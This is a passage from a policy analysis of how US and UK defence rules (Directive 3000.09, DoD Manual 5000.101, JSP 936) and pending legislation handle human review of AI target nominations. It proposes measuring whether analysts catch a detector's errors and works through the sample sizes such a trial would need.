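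| Provision | Who receives the information | What it contains | When | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability, 1.2.a(2)(c) | "Relevant personnel", undefined | Technologies and data sources | Not stated; a design requirement | None |
| Interface, 1.2.a(3) | Trained operators | Who does what, system status, on and off procedures | In operation, by implication | None |
| Training, 2.9.b(7)–(8) | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations | Before use, with periodic review | Certified training, no error rate |
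| Testing, section 3 | Testers and overseeing offices, by implication | Whether the system works as anticipated | Before fielding and after changes | Whatever the design requirements set |
| Fielding review, 4.1.d | Three senior officials | Whether interfaces and training allow appropriate judgement | Before fielding | A demonstration with no pass mark |

Another drawback of the fielding review is that it covers only some autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt under paragraph 1.2.d(1) and go through ordinary acquisition procedures, although the design, training and testing rules still apply to them. The department therefore requires its most explicit demonstration of human judgement only for weapons that can choose targets without a person, even though a person's approval is the main safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons.

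This makes some sense if the person who picks each target exercises judgement in doing so, since senior officials have limited time. But the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if "operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets, and it sets no standard for how well the operator uses that control. The imaginary reviewer who approves all 1,000 nominations without looking retains control in this sense.

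Procedure alone can determine which category a weapon falls into. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack. That requirement makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. If the department fields a weapon with no autonomous mode, the requirement also removes the need for senior review, however little the operator learns from the screen.

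Approving targets as a group weakens the operator's role further. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may pursue them one by one, since nobody has checked the vehicles it will now find. A reviewer who judged the original formation correctly would still have had no chance to reject a tractor that a drone later mistakes for one of the tanks.

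### Whether nomination software is covered

All these rules apply to weapon systems, and paragraph 1.1.b(7), added in 2023, excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The exclusion may only make an existing limit explicit, since the 2012 version also applied to weapon systems, but a program office can now cite it to argue that a system is exempt.

The directive leaves "weapon system" to the department's dictionary, which has long defined it as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency. How much software counts as related equipment is debatable.

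A detector installed in an armed drone, where it marks vehicles for the drone's operator to approve, is almost certainly covered by the directive, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising selected targets. The same detector could also run on a headquarters server with no weapon attached, where it could make exactly the same mistakes. An analyst would approve the vehicles it marks, and hours later a pilot who has never seen its output would bomb them.

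Three things suggest that the headquarters version falls outside the directive. It releases no weapons. The armed forces also have separate rules for choosing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction from the Joint Chiefs on how to identify and approve targets. Finally, people who want the directive to cover such software generally treat this as a change. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it,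 as a weapon system in its own right, and adds that this would require a new definition.

The best argument for covering planning software is that it is becoming harder to distinguish from a weapon. A Maven user can go from a detected target to a strike order in one program, so it seems artificial to call the last part of that process a weapon system and the first part office software. The revised definition of "target selection" also supports this argument. It changed from the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" in 2012, which is plainly a decision, to the "identification" of a target "for engagement" in 2023. Nomination software is designed to identify targets.

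The new definition does not settle the matter, because it explains a term used in the directive but does not extend the directive to more systems. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) seems to have taken a similar view. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He wanted the update to address such recommendations, but he listed them separately from both kinds of weapon.

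The directive probably covers software built into a weapon but not software that only nominates targets. A program like Maven falls between the two, and nobody outside the department can check how officials have classified it. In its June report on the planned revision, DefenseScoop (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Even a ruling that the directive covers Maven might not help the analyst who checks the labels. The interface clause protects the "operator", whom the glossary defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. In the headquarters case, that is most obviously the pilot. The analyst might therefore have no right under the directive to an understandable screen, despite possibly being the last person to look critically at the detector's output.

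### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive has used this phrase since 2012 without defining it. The diplomats who defended the phrase in 2016 considered its vagueness deliberate. According to Just Security, the right level depends on factors including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

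Differences in available time are reason enough for a flexible standard. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and would lose the ship if someone insisted on checking each missile. A targeting cell may have days to study one building. A single minimum for both would have to be low enough for the ship's crew, which would make it useless for the cell. A vague standard at least lets officials demand much more of the cell.

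The officials who interpret "appropriate" are equally free to demand very little, and they work for the department that wants the weapon. Negligence law also depends on a vague word, "reasonable", but judges publish their rulings, and over the years people learn what the word requires. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its decisions under the directive, so "appropriate" has acquired no such public meaning.

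Designers must "allow" operators to exercise judgement, but a system can allow this even if its users seldom do it. For example, a screen that gives a reviewer ten seconds and a "reject" button allows judgement. A separate paragraph requires people who operate the weapons to use "appropriate care", which again uses the word "appropriate".

The arguments for flexibility are all compatible with requiring each program to choose its own standard and write it down before testing begins. The ship's program could set a time limit in seconds and accept a high rate of false alarms, while the targeting cell's program could require reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors. Each standard would suit its setting, and testing could show that a program had failed to meet it.

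In March 2026 Human Rights Watch suggested that the Pentagon's January memorandum on AI strategy had dropped the human-judgement requirement. The memorandum's public text does not mention Directive 3000.09, and Hegseth's order to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum made it reasonable to worry about the direction of policy. But omitting a directive from a strategy does not cancel it, and the order five months later to update the directive would have made little sense if the department had already abandoned it.

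### The June 2026 order

That order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. Besides the update within 90 days, it requires a review every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". An annual review could help reviewers, because a detector's weaknesses change with each new model and just over ten years passed between the directive's two main versions. It also gives officials a yearly chance to remove requirements they find inconvenient.

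The update must be consistent with the memorandum's own policy, which requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That list does not include explainability, transparency or traceability. The memorandum does not order the department to delete the explainability clause, but anyone who wanted to keep it would have to find support elsewhere. "Controllable" is the most useful word for a reviewer, because the White House defines it to include the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Monitoring outcomes seriously would require counting wrong nominations. However, the same policy section also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a trial to count wrong nominations could be seen as one because it takes time.

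Gallego asked Hegseth for safeguards in case the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough for proper analysis.

Since the deadline passed, the department has continued to reorganise its work on autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on the next steps towards a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, which is due to start operating by October 2027. The article does not mention a revised directive. That is weak evidence that none exists, and the department could have finished one without releasing it. Until a text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the department has kept the explainability clause.

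### The 2027 authorization bill

Congress may settle some of these questions by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes provisions that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording keeps the directive's term "appropriate" but improves on its requirement that designers make judgement possible, because the department would have to make sure that people exercise it.

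The committee also tried to specify what this involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene, the people controlling it must receive "adequate monitoring data", and the system must record the data and logic behind target selection. "Adequate monitoring data" could include a calibrated confidence score, or it could mean just status lights. The records would be more specific than anything the directive requires, because they concern the selection of targets and not just the technology in general. An investigator could use them to find out why the software chose the seed drill. As Liang describes the provision, though, it requires that the records be kept but not that a reviewer see them before the strike.

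Another provision, which may be more useful, would have the committee set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses include wrong nominations that reviewers caught, the department would start collecting real examples of correct rejection. To calculate how often reviewers catch wrong nominations, it would also need the ones they approved, some of which would never be discovered. But testers could plant the recorded errors in trials, where they would be more realistic than invented ones.

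The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring the systems work as anticipated. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would instruct the department to update the directive, taking many of the same issues into account. But its scope may make it more important to reviewers, because it would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. The Senate's record-keeping rules would do little to help the analyst at headquarters if they applied only to weapons.

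The Senate committee voted 18–9 to send its bill to the full Senate, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The committee had accepted an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans involved in the kill chain, but Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency. In the summer, Liang judged the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

A statute would also be harder to set aside than the directive. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. Congress has responded with a section on notification of such waivers in the 2026 authorization act, which the AI law database AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive far more, including the directive's rules on explainability, interfaces and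 training, because those rules are not in statute.

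## How American guidance turns principles into tests

Directive 3000.09 requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and AI Officer to work together to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the Department of Defense's ethical principles into practice. For "Traceable", a useful requirement might be one that analysts could fail, such as being able, after a course on a detector, to name the three kinds of object it most often mistakes for a rocket launcher.

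The directive set no deadline, and the two officials do not appear to have published a finished set of requirements. The department has published a strategy, an online questionnaire, four test frameworks, several guidebooks and a binding manual. Most of their provisions can be met with a document or a survey of how much users trust the system. One item in the manual could require testers to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, but it sets no passing score.

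### The strategy and the Toolkit

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* in June 2022. It contains more than 60 "lines of effort", according to *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), an announcement by the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). These are tasks for the department's own offices, such as building tools and writing guidance, and each is complete when the office delivers the product. The Pathway follows the tenets of the 2021 memorandum, including its loosely worded call for "algorithm confidence metrics".

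The Toolkit, released in November 2023, was one of the Pathway's main products. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* website says it has two parts, assessment questions that follow a project from design to use and tools that help staff answer them. The department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains that staff also get a list of "statements of concern", which they can use as a starting point for plans to reduce risk.

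A team building the detector could use the Toolkit to record a concern that analysts will over-rely on its output, plan a training module in response, and file the plan. This is worth doing because someone will have thought about farm machinery before the system reaches a headquarters, but the resulting document only describes what the team intends. A conscientious team might decide that it also needs a trial with reviewers, but a hurried team that stopped at the training module would still have used the Toolkit properly. Because the Toolkit is voluntary, a team could also ignore it.

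The Toolkit's designers had also hoped to learn from results. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a set of slides from an information centre that the department sponsors, lists "empirical tracking" of how responsible AI affects mission success among the Toolkit's priorities. The web application was then still a "minimum viable product", or first usable version. By September 2025 there was a shorter edition for rapid deployment that shows only the most essential questions, according to slides by Johnson (2025), the department's head of responsible AI. A shorter questionnaire is more likely to get honest answers, but it still collects answers rather than measuring results.

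### The frameworks and guidebooks

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI. They cover models, human-systems integration (how well people and a system work together), systems integration and operational use. Their stated aim is to build trust in the department's AI systems.

The human-systems framework is the one relevant to reviewers. CDAO presents it on its resources page as a guide to what a test and evaluation strategy should consider. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) condenses it into recommended actions for such a strategy. A tester who follows the recommendations therefore produces a plan, which may or may not lead to a measurement of reviewers' decisions.

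The guidebook also names "calibrated trust" and "human-machine teaming" as areas where testing will be critical. Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as it deserves. This is a better goal than trust alone, because analysts should not trust a poor detector. But trust is hard to observe directly. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) gives the definitions the department follows, in which trustworthiness is a property of the system and trust is a state "in the mind of human beings". Testers will tend to measure trust with questionnaires, since the easiest way to measure a state of mind is to ask people about it.

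Guidebooks are only advice. According to CSIAC's (2025) map of the department's test policy, a requirement to test reviewers would have to be in an instruction or a manual.

### The operational test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs *operational testing*, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. (Developmental testing happens earlier, while engineers can still easily change the design.)

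The manual covers some software that Directive 3000.09 probably misses. It applies to AI-enabled systems the department acquires, whether or not they are weapons. Its definition of these systems includes any software tool that uses AI, so the manual should cover the detector on a headquarters server. Its items on people also refer to the "user", which plainly includes an analyst who checks labels, while the directive's "operator" may not.

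The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. The department concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Most object detectors work this way, but newer decision-support systems may not. The Pentagon's AI projects for 2026 include agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. If those agents run on large language models, as seems likely, the manual does not yet apply to them.

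These are the items in which the Department of Defense comes closest to the reviewer's problem:

| Subject and paragraph | Wording | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, 3.3.a(2) | "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans" | An engineer's assessment or a user survey |
| Accuracy, 3.3.a(3)(c) | "how often the DoD system correctly performs its assigned tasks" | A measured share of right answers |
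| Predictability, 3.3.a(3)(d) | How far the user "can predict and interpret actions" of the system | A survey, or a quiz about what the system will do |
| Confidence, 3.3.a(3)(e) | "The existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" | A trust questionnaire |
| Unexpected behaviour, 3.3.a(3)(f) | "The user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" | Measured reviewer decisions, on a favourable reading |
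| Teaming, 3.3.a(3)(h) | "Operational effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming" | Any measure of the team that testers choose |
| Teaming plan, 4.1.a(7) | "the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy" | A document |
| Ethical principles, 4.1.a(8) | "Document and demonstrate alignment" | A document |

The item on confidence uses the word in yet another sense, to mean the user's trust in the system. This is an odd thing to test for, because analysts can place great trust in a detector that doesn't deserve it. None of the manual's procedures requires testers to check whether the screen shows how uncertain an output is or whether displayed scores are well calibrated.

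The item on unexpected behaviour is the most promising, because testers cannot judge whether users recognise and react to a problem without giving them one. But the word "unexpected" leaves room for interpretation. If everyone knows that the detector is wrong one time in ten, a wrong label is arguably expected, and testers could reserve the item for failures such as crashes and frozen video. The stated purpose supports counting wrong labels as well, since users are supposed to prevent unintended "mission outcomes", which surely include an air strike on a seed drill. However, a test team could exclude wrong labels without breaking any rule.

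Accuracy has the weakness described at the start. The manual counts the human as part of the system elsewhere in the same list, so testers could reasonably score the detector and the analyst together. The pair would then score 90% even if the analyst approved everything.

Testers must also define when they have tested enough, but the manual's examples all concern data, such as how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the real environment. The manual sets no minimum number of reviewers or decisions. Although the manual is binding, it refers testers to the Toolkit, a voluntary questionnaire, "for specifics" on the ethical principles.

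### How a system can pass while reviewers approve its mistakes

Suppose the detector's program office has documented the system accurately, but the analyst now looking at the seed drill hasn't read any of the documents. The data card records that the training images came from deserts, the model card gives the accuracy as 90%, and the test plan has a chapter on human-machine teaming.

Testers then survey the analysts, who say on average that they expect the detector to be right 90% of the time. It is right exactly that often, so their trust is calibrated. They may still approve every nomination, because an analyst who gives every label the same 90% chance of being right has no particular reason to reject any of them. To catch a wrong label, the analyst has to doubt that particular one, and a survey about the detector as a whole cannot measure whether this happens.

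Trust scores can improve while the review gets worse. A polished explanation beside each label might raise analysts' trust but make them less inclined to look at the image again, and testers who had only the survey would report an improvement.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by CDAO staff, shows how a measured result could fit into the existing paperwork. It proposes that each program build an *assurance case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. It treats explainability as a way to control some risks by helping users avoid certain mishaps. A program can test this by comparing reviewers who see explanations with reviewers who don't. If explanations reduce the risk of striking a wrong target, the reviewers who see them should reject more wrong nominations without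 rejecting many more valid ones.

A program could include that claim in its assurance case and attach trial results. It could also omit the claim, because Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave many details open, including the choice of risk-assessment methods. They define a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the argument and have accepted it, so the final check again depends on a state of mind, this time that of officials.

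Better model testing would not fill the gap. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, points out that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations.

### What a test of reviewers needs

In a proper test, analysts would review a series of valid and wrong nominations with the information, time and workload they would have on duty. Testers would count how many of each the analysts reject.

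The manual already requires testers to keep an independent set of test data, hidden from the developers and representative of real operations, and they need to know what is in the images to score the model. Running the detector on these images will produce some nominations that are wrong in the ways it tends to be wrong, and testers could show the nominations to analysts to see whether they catch the errors. These errors would make a better test than invented ones, because an analyst who rejects a school bus labelled as a launcher has not proved much. The manual's glossary defines *negative testing* as deliberately giving software invalid inputs to see how it copes, and a trial with planted errors would test analysts in a similar way.

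How many wrong nominations would testers need? Suppose they want to compare two screens, and that reviewers reject 60% of wrong nominations with one and 40% with the other. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (the *power* of the test), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (the *significance level*). The usual approximation for two equal groups is:

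n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

Here n is the number of wrong nominations reviewers must judge with each screen. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are points on the bell curve for the chosen significance and power. The second bracket measures how much the two rates would vary by chance. Rounding up gives 95 wrong nominations per screen, and slightly different versions of the formula give a few more.

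If one nomination in ten is wrong, reviewers have to work through about 950 nominations per screen to see 95 wrong ones, or 1,900 for both screens. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a 60% catch rate against 50%, would take far more: about 385 wrong nominations, and so 3,850 reviews, per screen. Checking a single screen against a fixed pass mark takes fewer reviews. If the pass mark is 40% and reviewers actually catch 60%, about 48 wrong nominations are enough.

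Testers can shorten the trial by planting extra errors. If half the nominations are wrong, each screen needs only 190 reviews. But analysts would soon notice that the detector kept failing and would check more carefully than they do on duty, so the trial would overstate their performance. It would also include only 95 valid nominations per screen. If analysts rejected 6% of those, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, too wide to show whether a screen had merely made them more cautious. Making a quarter of the nominations wrong, which takes 380 reviews per screen, might be a tolerable compromise.

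All these numbers assume that the decisions are independent, as though 95 different people had each judged one wrong nomination. In practice each analyst would judge many. Some people are suspicious by habit and others are trusting, so a person's tenth decision partly repeats what the first nine have shown. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong nominations each reviewer judges and ρ (rho) is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. If each person judges ten wrong nominations and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Testers would then need about 181 wrong nominations per screen instead of 95, which means 19 reviewers.

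More nominations can't always make up for too few reviewers. With five reviewers per screen and the same ρ, the trial could run for months and still fall short, because their decisions would never provide more information than 50 independent ones. Using too few images causes a similar problem, since 95 decisions about one seed drill mainly show how people react to it.

Testers can save some effort by having each analyst use both screens, so that differences in how suspicious the analysts are don't skew the comparison. The analysts would need new images the second time, and half should start with each screen in case they improve with practice.

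Even without these savings, the test would take modest effort. At the ordinary error rate of one in ten, each of the 19 reviewers would judge about 100 nominations, which would take less than two hours if checking a label takes a minute. Finding 38 trained analysts to compare two screens would inconvenience a busy command, but not much more than a flight test would. Later stages of review would be much harder to test this way because staff may spend days on one target.

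### The test offices since 2025

The office that wrote the manual has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The order did not cancel the manual. The armed services have their own agencies to run the tests, while the director's office approves test plans for major programs and others on its oversight list. The cut therefore leaves fewer reviewers outside the services who might object that a plan's "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy" consists of a survey. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes a further cut to the office's funding, which would reduce their number again.

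In September 2025, another part of the department completed a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, which covers Directive 3000.09 among other policies (Department of Defense, 2025). Johnson was still promoting the Toolkit that month, under the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the Pathway, the Toolkit, the test frameworks or the manual. Hegseth's January 2026 order to align AI guidance with his new strategy could change any of them. The drive to remove barriers could affect the manual most, because only the manual contains binding test procedures, while the other documents give advice that can be ignored without a waiver.

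The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly according to Holland & Knight, cannot waive requirements set by statute. The manual cites several federal statutes as the basis for the test director's authority, so the board could not abolish operational testing where the law requires it. The board could waive the items on users' confidence and their ability to recognise unexpected behaviour, because those are departmental policy. Before the board existed, the test director could approve exceptions to the manual for systems on the oversight list.

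The reorganisation has also given the research under secretary two jobs with competing aims. Under the directive, this official is supposed to help write testable requirements for the ethical principles. Under the January memoranda, the same official is the department's sole chief technology officer, receives monthly reports on how fast the leading AI projects are deploying, and has a new group for clearing "bureaucratic blockers". The CDAO, which is supposed to help write the requirements, is now part of the under secretary's organisation. The under secretary could therefore order a reviewer trial for every targeting system without much negotiation, but a trial would probably appear as a delay in the monthly reports.

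The delay need not be long. A two-hour session with a few dozen analysts fits within Hegseth's 30-day limit for new commercial models if the test images are ready, though testers would have to repeat it each time a model is replaced. Military exercises would be a convenient place to run it. The department now plans to review the resources of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to use targeting software in them. Testers could then plant errors in the software's target nominations.

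## British defence rules on understanding AI systems

The UK Ministry of Defence set out five ethical principles for military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). The third, "Understanding", covers a system's outputs as well as the system itself, which neither the American nor the NATO principle does. This difference is important for a reviewer, at least on paper.

### Systems and their outputs

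The ministry requires that "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must also make the means of reaching this understanding an explicit part of the system. "Appropriately" and "relevant" are as vague as the wording of the American text, but the British rule adds outputs. An analyst who has taken a good course on the detector but does not know why it marked a seed drill as a rocket launcher understands the system but not its output. This would satisfy the American "Traceable" principle but arguably not the British rule.

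The ministry's commentary on the principle is mostly about systems, though. Understanding "may include" knowing a system's general strengths and limitations, "may require" knowing where not to use it, and "may also demand" knowing how well it performs and how it fails. The analyst could learn all of that in a course before seeing any nominations.

The ministry also admits that some machine-learning systems are black boxes and "difficult to fully explain". It proposes auditing "either the systems or their outputs", to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable for them. An audit of outputs alone doesn't require any access to a model's reasoning. Auditors could take 500 of the detector's labels, find out what was really there and count the mistakes. They would learn a lot about the detector, but too late to help the person who had to approve any one of those labels. The standard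 is also subjective, because it depends on whether the officials in charge are satisfied.

### From principle to directive

Two years later the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into instructions for its own staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Part 1 is the directive and Part 2 is guidance. The ministry circulated Part 1 internally in the first half of 2024 and published version 1.1 that November. It promised a review at least every two years, so one is due, but no later version appears to be public as of December 2026.

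JSP 936 covers software that detects, recognises and identifies objects in surveillance data, as well as AI in decision-support tools. It therefore plainly includes a detector on a headquarters server, and avoids the argument over scope that surrounds the American directive on autonomy in weapons. It also covers large language models, whereas the American operational test manual excludes generative AI for now.

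The rules use "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as the context allows. A team that considers a "should" clause and decides not to follow it has not broken the rules.

The ministry accepts that some AI cannot meet every compulsory clause, and allows "tailoring" provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. A cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. That is unusually candid for an official directive, and a first attempt at regulating a fast-moving technology probably needs the flexibility. But outsiders can't tell from the text which requirements a given project meets today and which it only has a plan to meet.

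JSP 936 words the principle on understanding somewhat less strongly than the ministry did in 2022. The ministry wrote then that mechanisms for interpreting and understanding its systems "must" be an explicit part of design. Under the corresponding clause of JSP 936, teams "should" put such mechanisms in place. The directive also repeats the 2022 principle word for word and requires planning documents to include steps for meeting it. The "must" therefore arguably still applies, but a project manager working through the numbered paragraphs would more likely act on the "should".

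### Three words without definitions

The ministry does not define transparency, explainability or interpretability. The glossary in JSP 936 only expands abbreviations, so readers have to work out the meanings from how the terms are used.

The ministry is not quite consistent in how it uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability". It says understanding is "driven by a combination of transparency and explainability". It also says models should have "context appropriate interpretability", which means being transparent, including appropriate explanations of their output, and providing "measures of uncertainty" that the various stakeholders can understand. Interpretability therefore includes transparency and explainability, yet the section on interfaces lists all three as though they were separate qualities.

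The distinction between explainability and interpretability matters because, in JSP 936, only interpretability covers uncertainty. A supplier whose contract asked for an "explainable" detector could leave uncertainty off the screen and cite JSP 936's vocabulary in its defence.

The ministry writes that designers may know how they trained a network and still find it "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how it reached a particular decision. It says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing is therefore critical, because it lets people judge the overall risk of using a system even if nobody can explain any single operation.

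There is a good case for this position. A neural network's output may depend on a few million numbers, and a simple explanation of it could be wrong. Testing the system on cases with known answers at least gives evidence of how well it works. People also rely on many things they can't explain, such as each other's eyesight.

However, the ministry has replaced the reviewer's understanding of an output with a tester's confidence in the system. It could have closed part of this gap by requiring a calibrated confidence score for each output, since a score can be accurate even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it. But the clause on measures of uncertainty uses "should", which makes them a recommendation rather than a requirement.

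### Uncertainty and the limits of performance

That clause also lacks detail. It requires measures of uncertainty to be "understandable" but does not require them to be calibrated, so a score of 0.95 could meet the requirement even if detections with that score are right only 70% of the time. The ministry does not link the clause to the standard probability language that British intelligence analysts use.

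JSP 936 has a compulsory rule on uncertainty for when conditions change so fast that nobody is sure how a system will perform. The people who own the resulting risk must then understand the uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. That surely includes an analyst who checks labels, but a warning at the start of the week that the detector may perform poorly in a new region would be enough to comply.

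The rule on operating context is more useful. Project teams must define the conditions in which an AI component is meant to work and communicate them to people such as risk owners and operators. They must also supply enough information with each model for people to understand the risks of using it. This should include the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. In the running example, someone would have to tell analysts that the detector was built for deserts.

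Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations come from desert and 32 of them are wrong, while the other 200 come from farmland and 68 of them are wrong. The overall error rate is still 10%, but it is 4% in the desert and 34% on farmland. A reviewer who rejected every farmland nomination without looking at it would reject 68 of the 100 wrong nominations and 132 of the 900 valid ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.52, better than Reviewer A's 1.36. No commander would want targets reviewed that way, but an analyst who knew the two error rates could spend more time on the farmland images and do better than both Reviewer A and blanket rejection.

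The figures are invented, and real weaknesses are seldom so clear-cut. The example still shows that information about a system's limits can improve discrimination if it separates risky nominations from safe ones. The analyst also has to remember that information when a farmland image comes up, and the ministry doesn't require the screen to show a reminder.

Project teams must also set performance targets and demonstrate that they are met, to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces or supplements people, the team must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, one permitted approach is to show that the new arrangement is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one.

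An equivalence test has the advantage of not demanding perfection from software when people also make mistakes, but its result depends on whether one compares error rates or total errors. Suppose a targeting cell used to approve 100 targets a week, of which five were wrong. With the detector it approves 1,000, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the cell now approves eight times as many wrong targets. The ministry does not specify which comparison to make.

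### People, interfaces and records

The ministry requires "human-centred design". Teams must identify users and their needs, involve users in testing, and write human-factors requirements "with associated acceptance criteria". They must test software updates and retrained models with users, as well as the first release.

This clause comes closer than any other in JSP 936 to requiring a measured result. An acceptance criterion is a pass mark, and a team could set one for the share of planted errors that analysts must catch and the share of valid nominations they may reject. The team would then have to bring users back after retraining, when the detector's mistakes may have changed. However, each project chooses its own criteria, so a team could instead require only that four out of five users find the screen easy to read. Teams developing military capability must also follow the ministry's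 wider human factors process, but the ministry notes that neither that process nor the associated design standard specifically addresses AI.

One of three recommendations that bear more directly on over-reliance says that when AI gives an operator "advice", teams should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from. The stated aim is to understand how much influence the AI may have on the operator's decision. This is sensible to ask about a reviewer, who needs something besides the yellow box, such as a second image or a radio intercept, to check the label against. But teams could identify these sources in a design document, and the clause does not ask them to show the sources to the operator.

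If AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should make additional checks on its output. A team might count the reviewer as that expert, in which case no additional person would check the output.

Training should help users "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions". This is better than calibrating trust in general, because an analyst who trusts the detector more in the desert than on farmland has a reason to treat the seed drill differently. The ministry also calls it "essential" that training include unusual cases that strain the human and machine, though "essential" is not part of its own scheme of "must" and "should".

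| Clause in JSP 936 | Force | Who receives it | What it contains | When | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, para. 49 | Must | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | Not stated | None |
| Operating context, para. 75 | Must | Risk owners, operators and others | Conditions the AI is designed for | Not stated | None |
| User-centred activities, para. 122 | Must | Project team | User needs and requirements | Throughout the system's life | Acceptance criteria the project sets |
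| Advice to operators, para. 42 | Should | Not stated | Alternative sources and their origin | Not stated | None |
| Interface design, para. 123 | Should | Users | Enough to understand the system's behaviour | In use, by implication | None |
| Training needs, para. 130 | Should | Users | Behaviour, performance and limitations | In training | None |
| Interpretability, para. 167 | Should | "Various stakeholders" | Explanations of output and measures of uncertainty | Not stated | None |

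Nearly all the clauses that would change what the reviewer sees beside a target nomination are recommendations. One exception is the rule that products such as documents and images must be clearly labelled if AI helped to produce them. A lawyer who opened a target folder after the analyst had finished with it would then know that AI had been involved, but not the system's confidence level.

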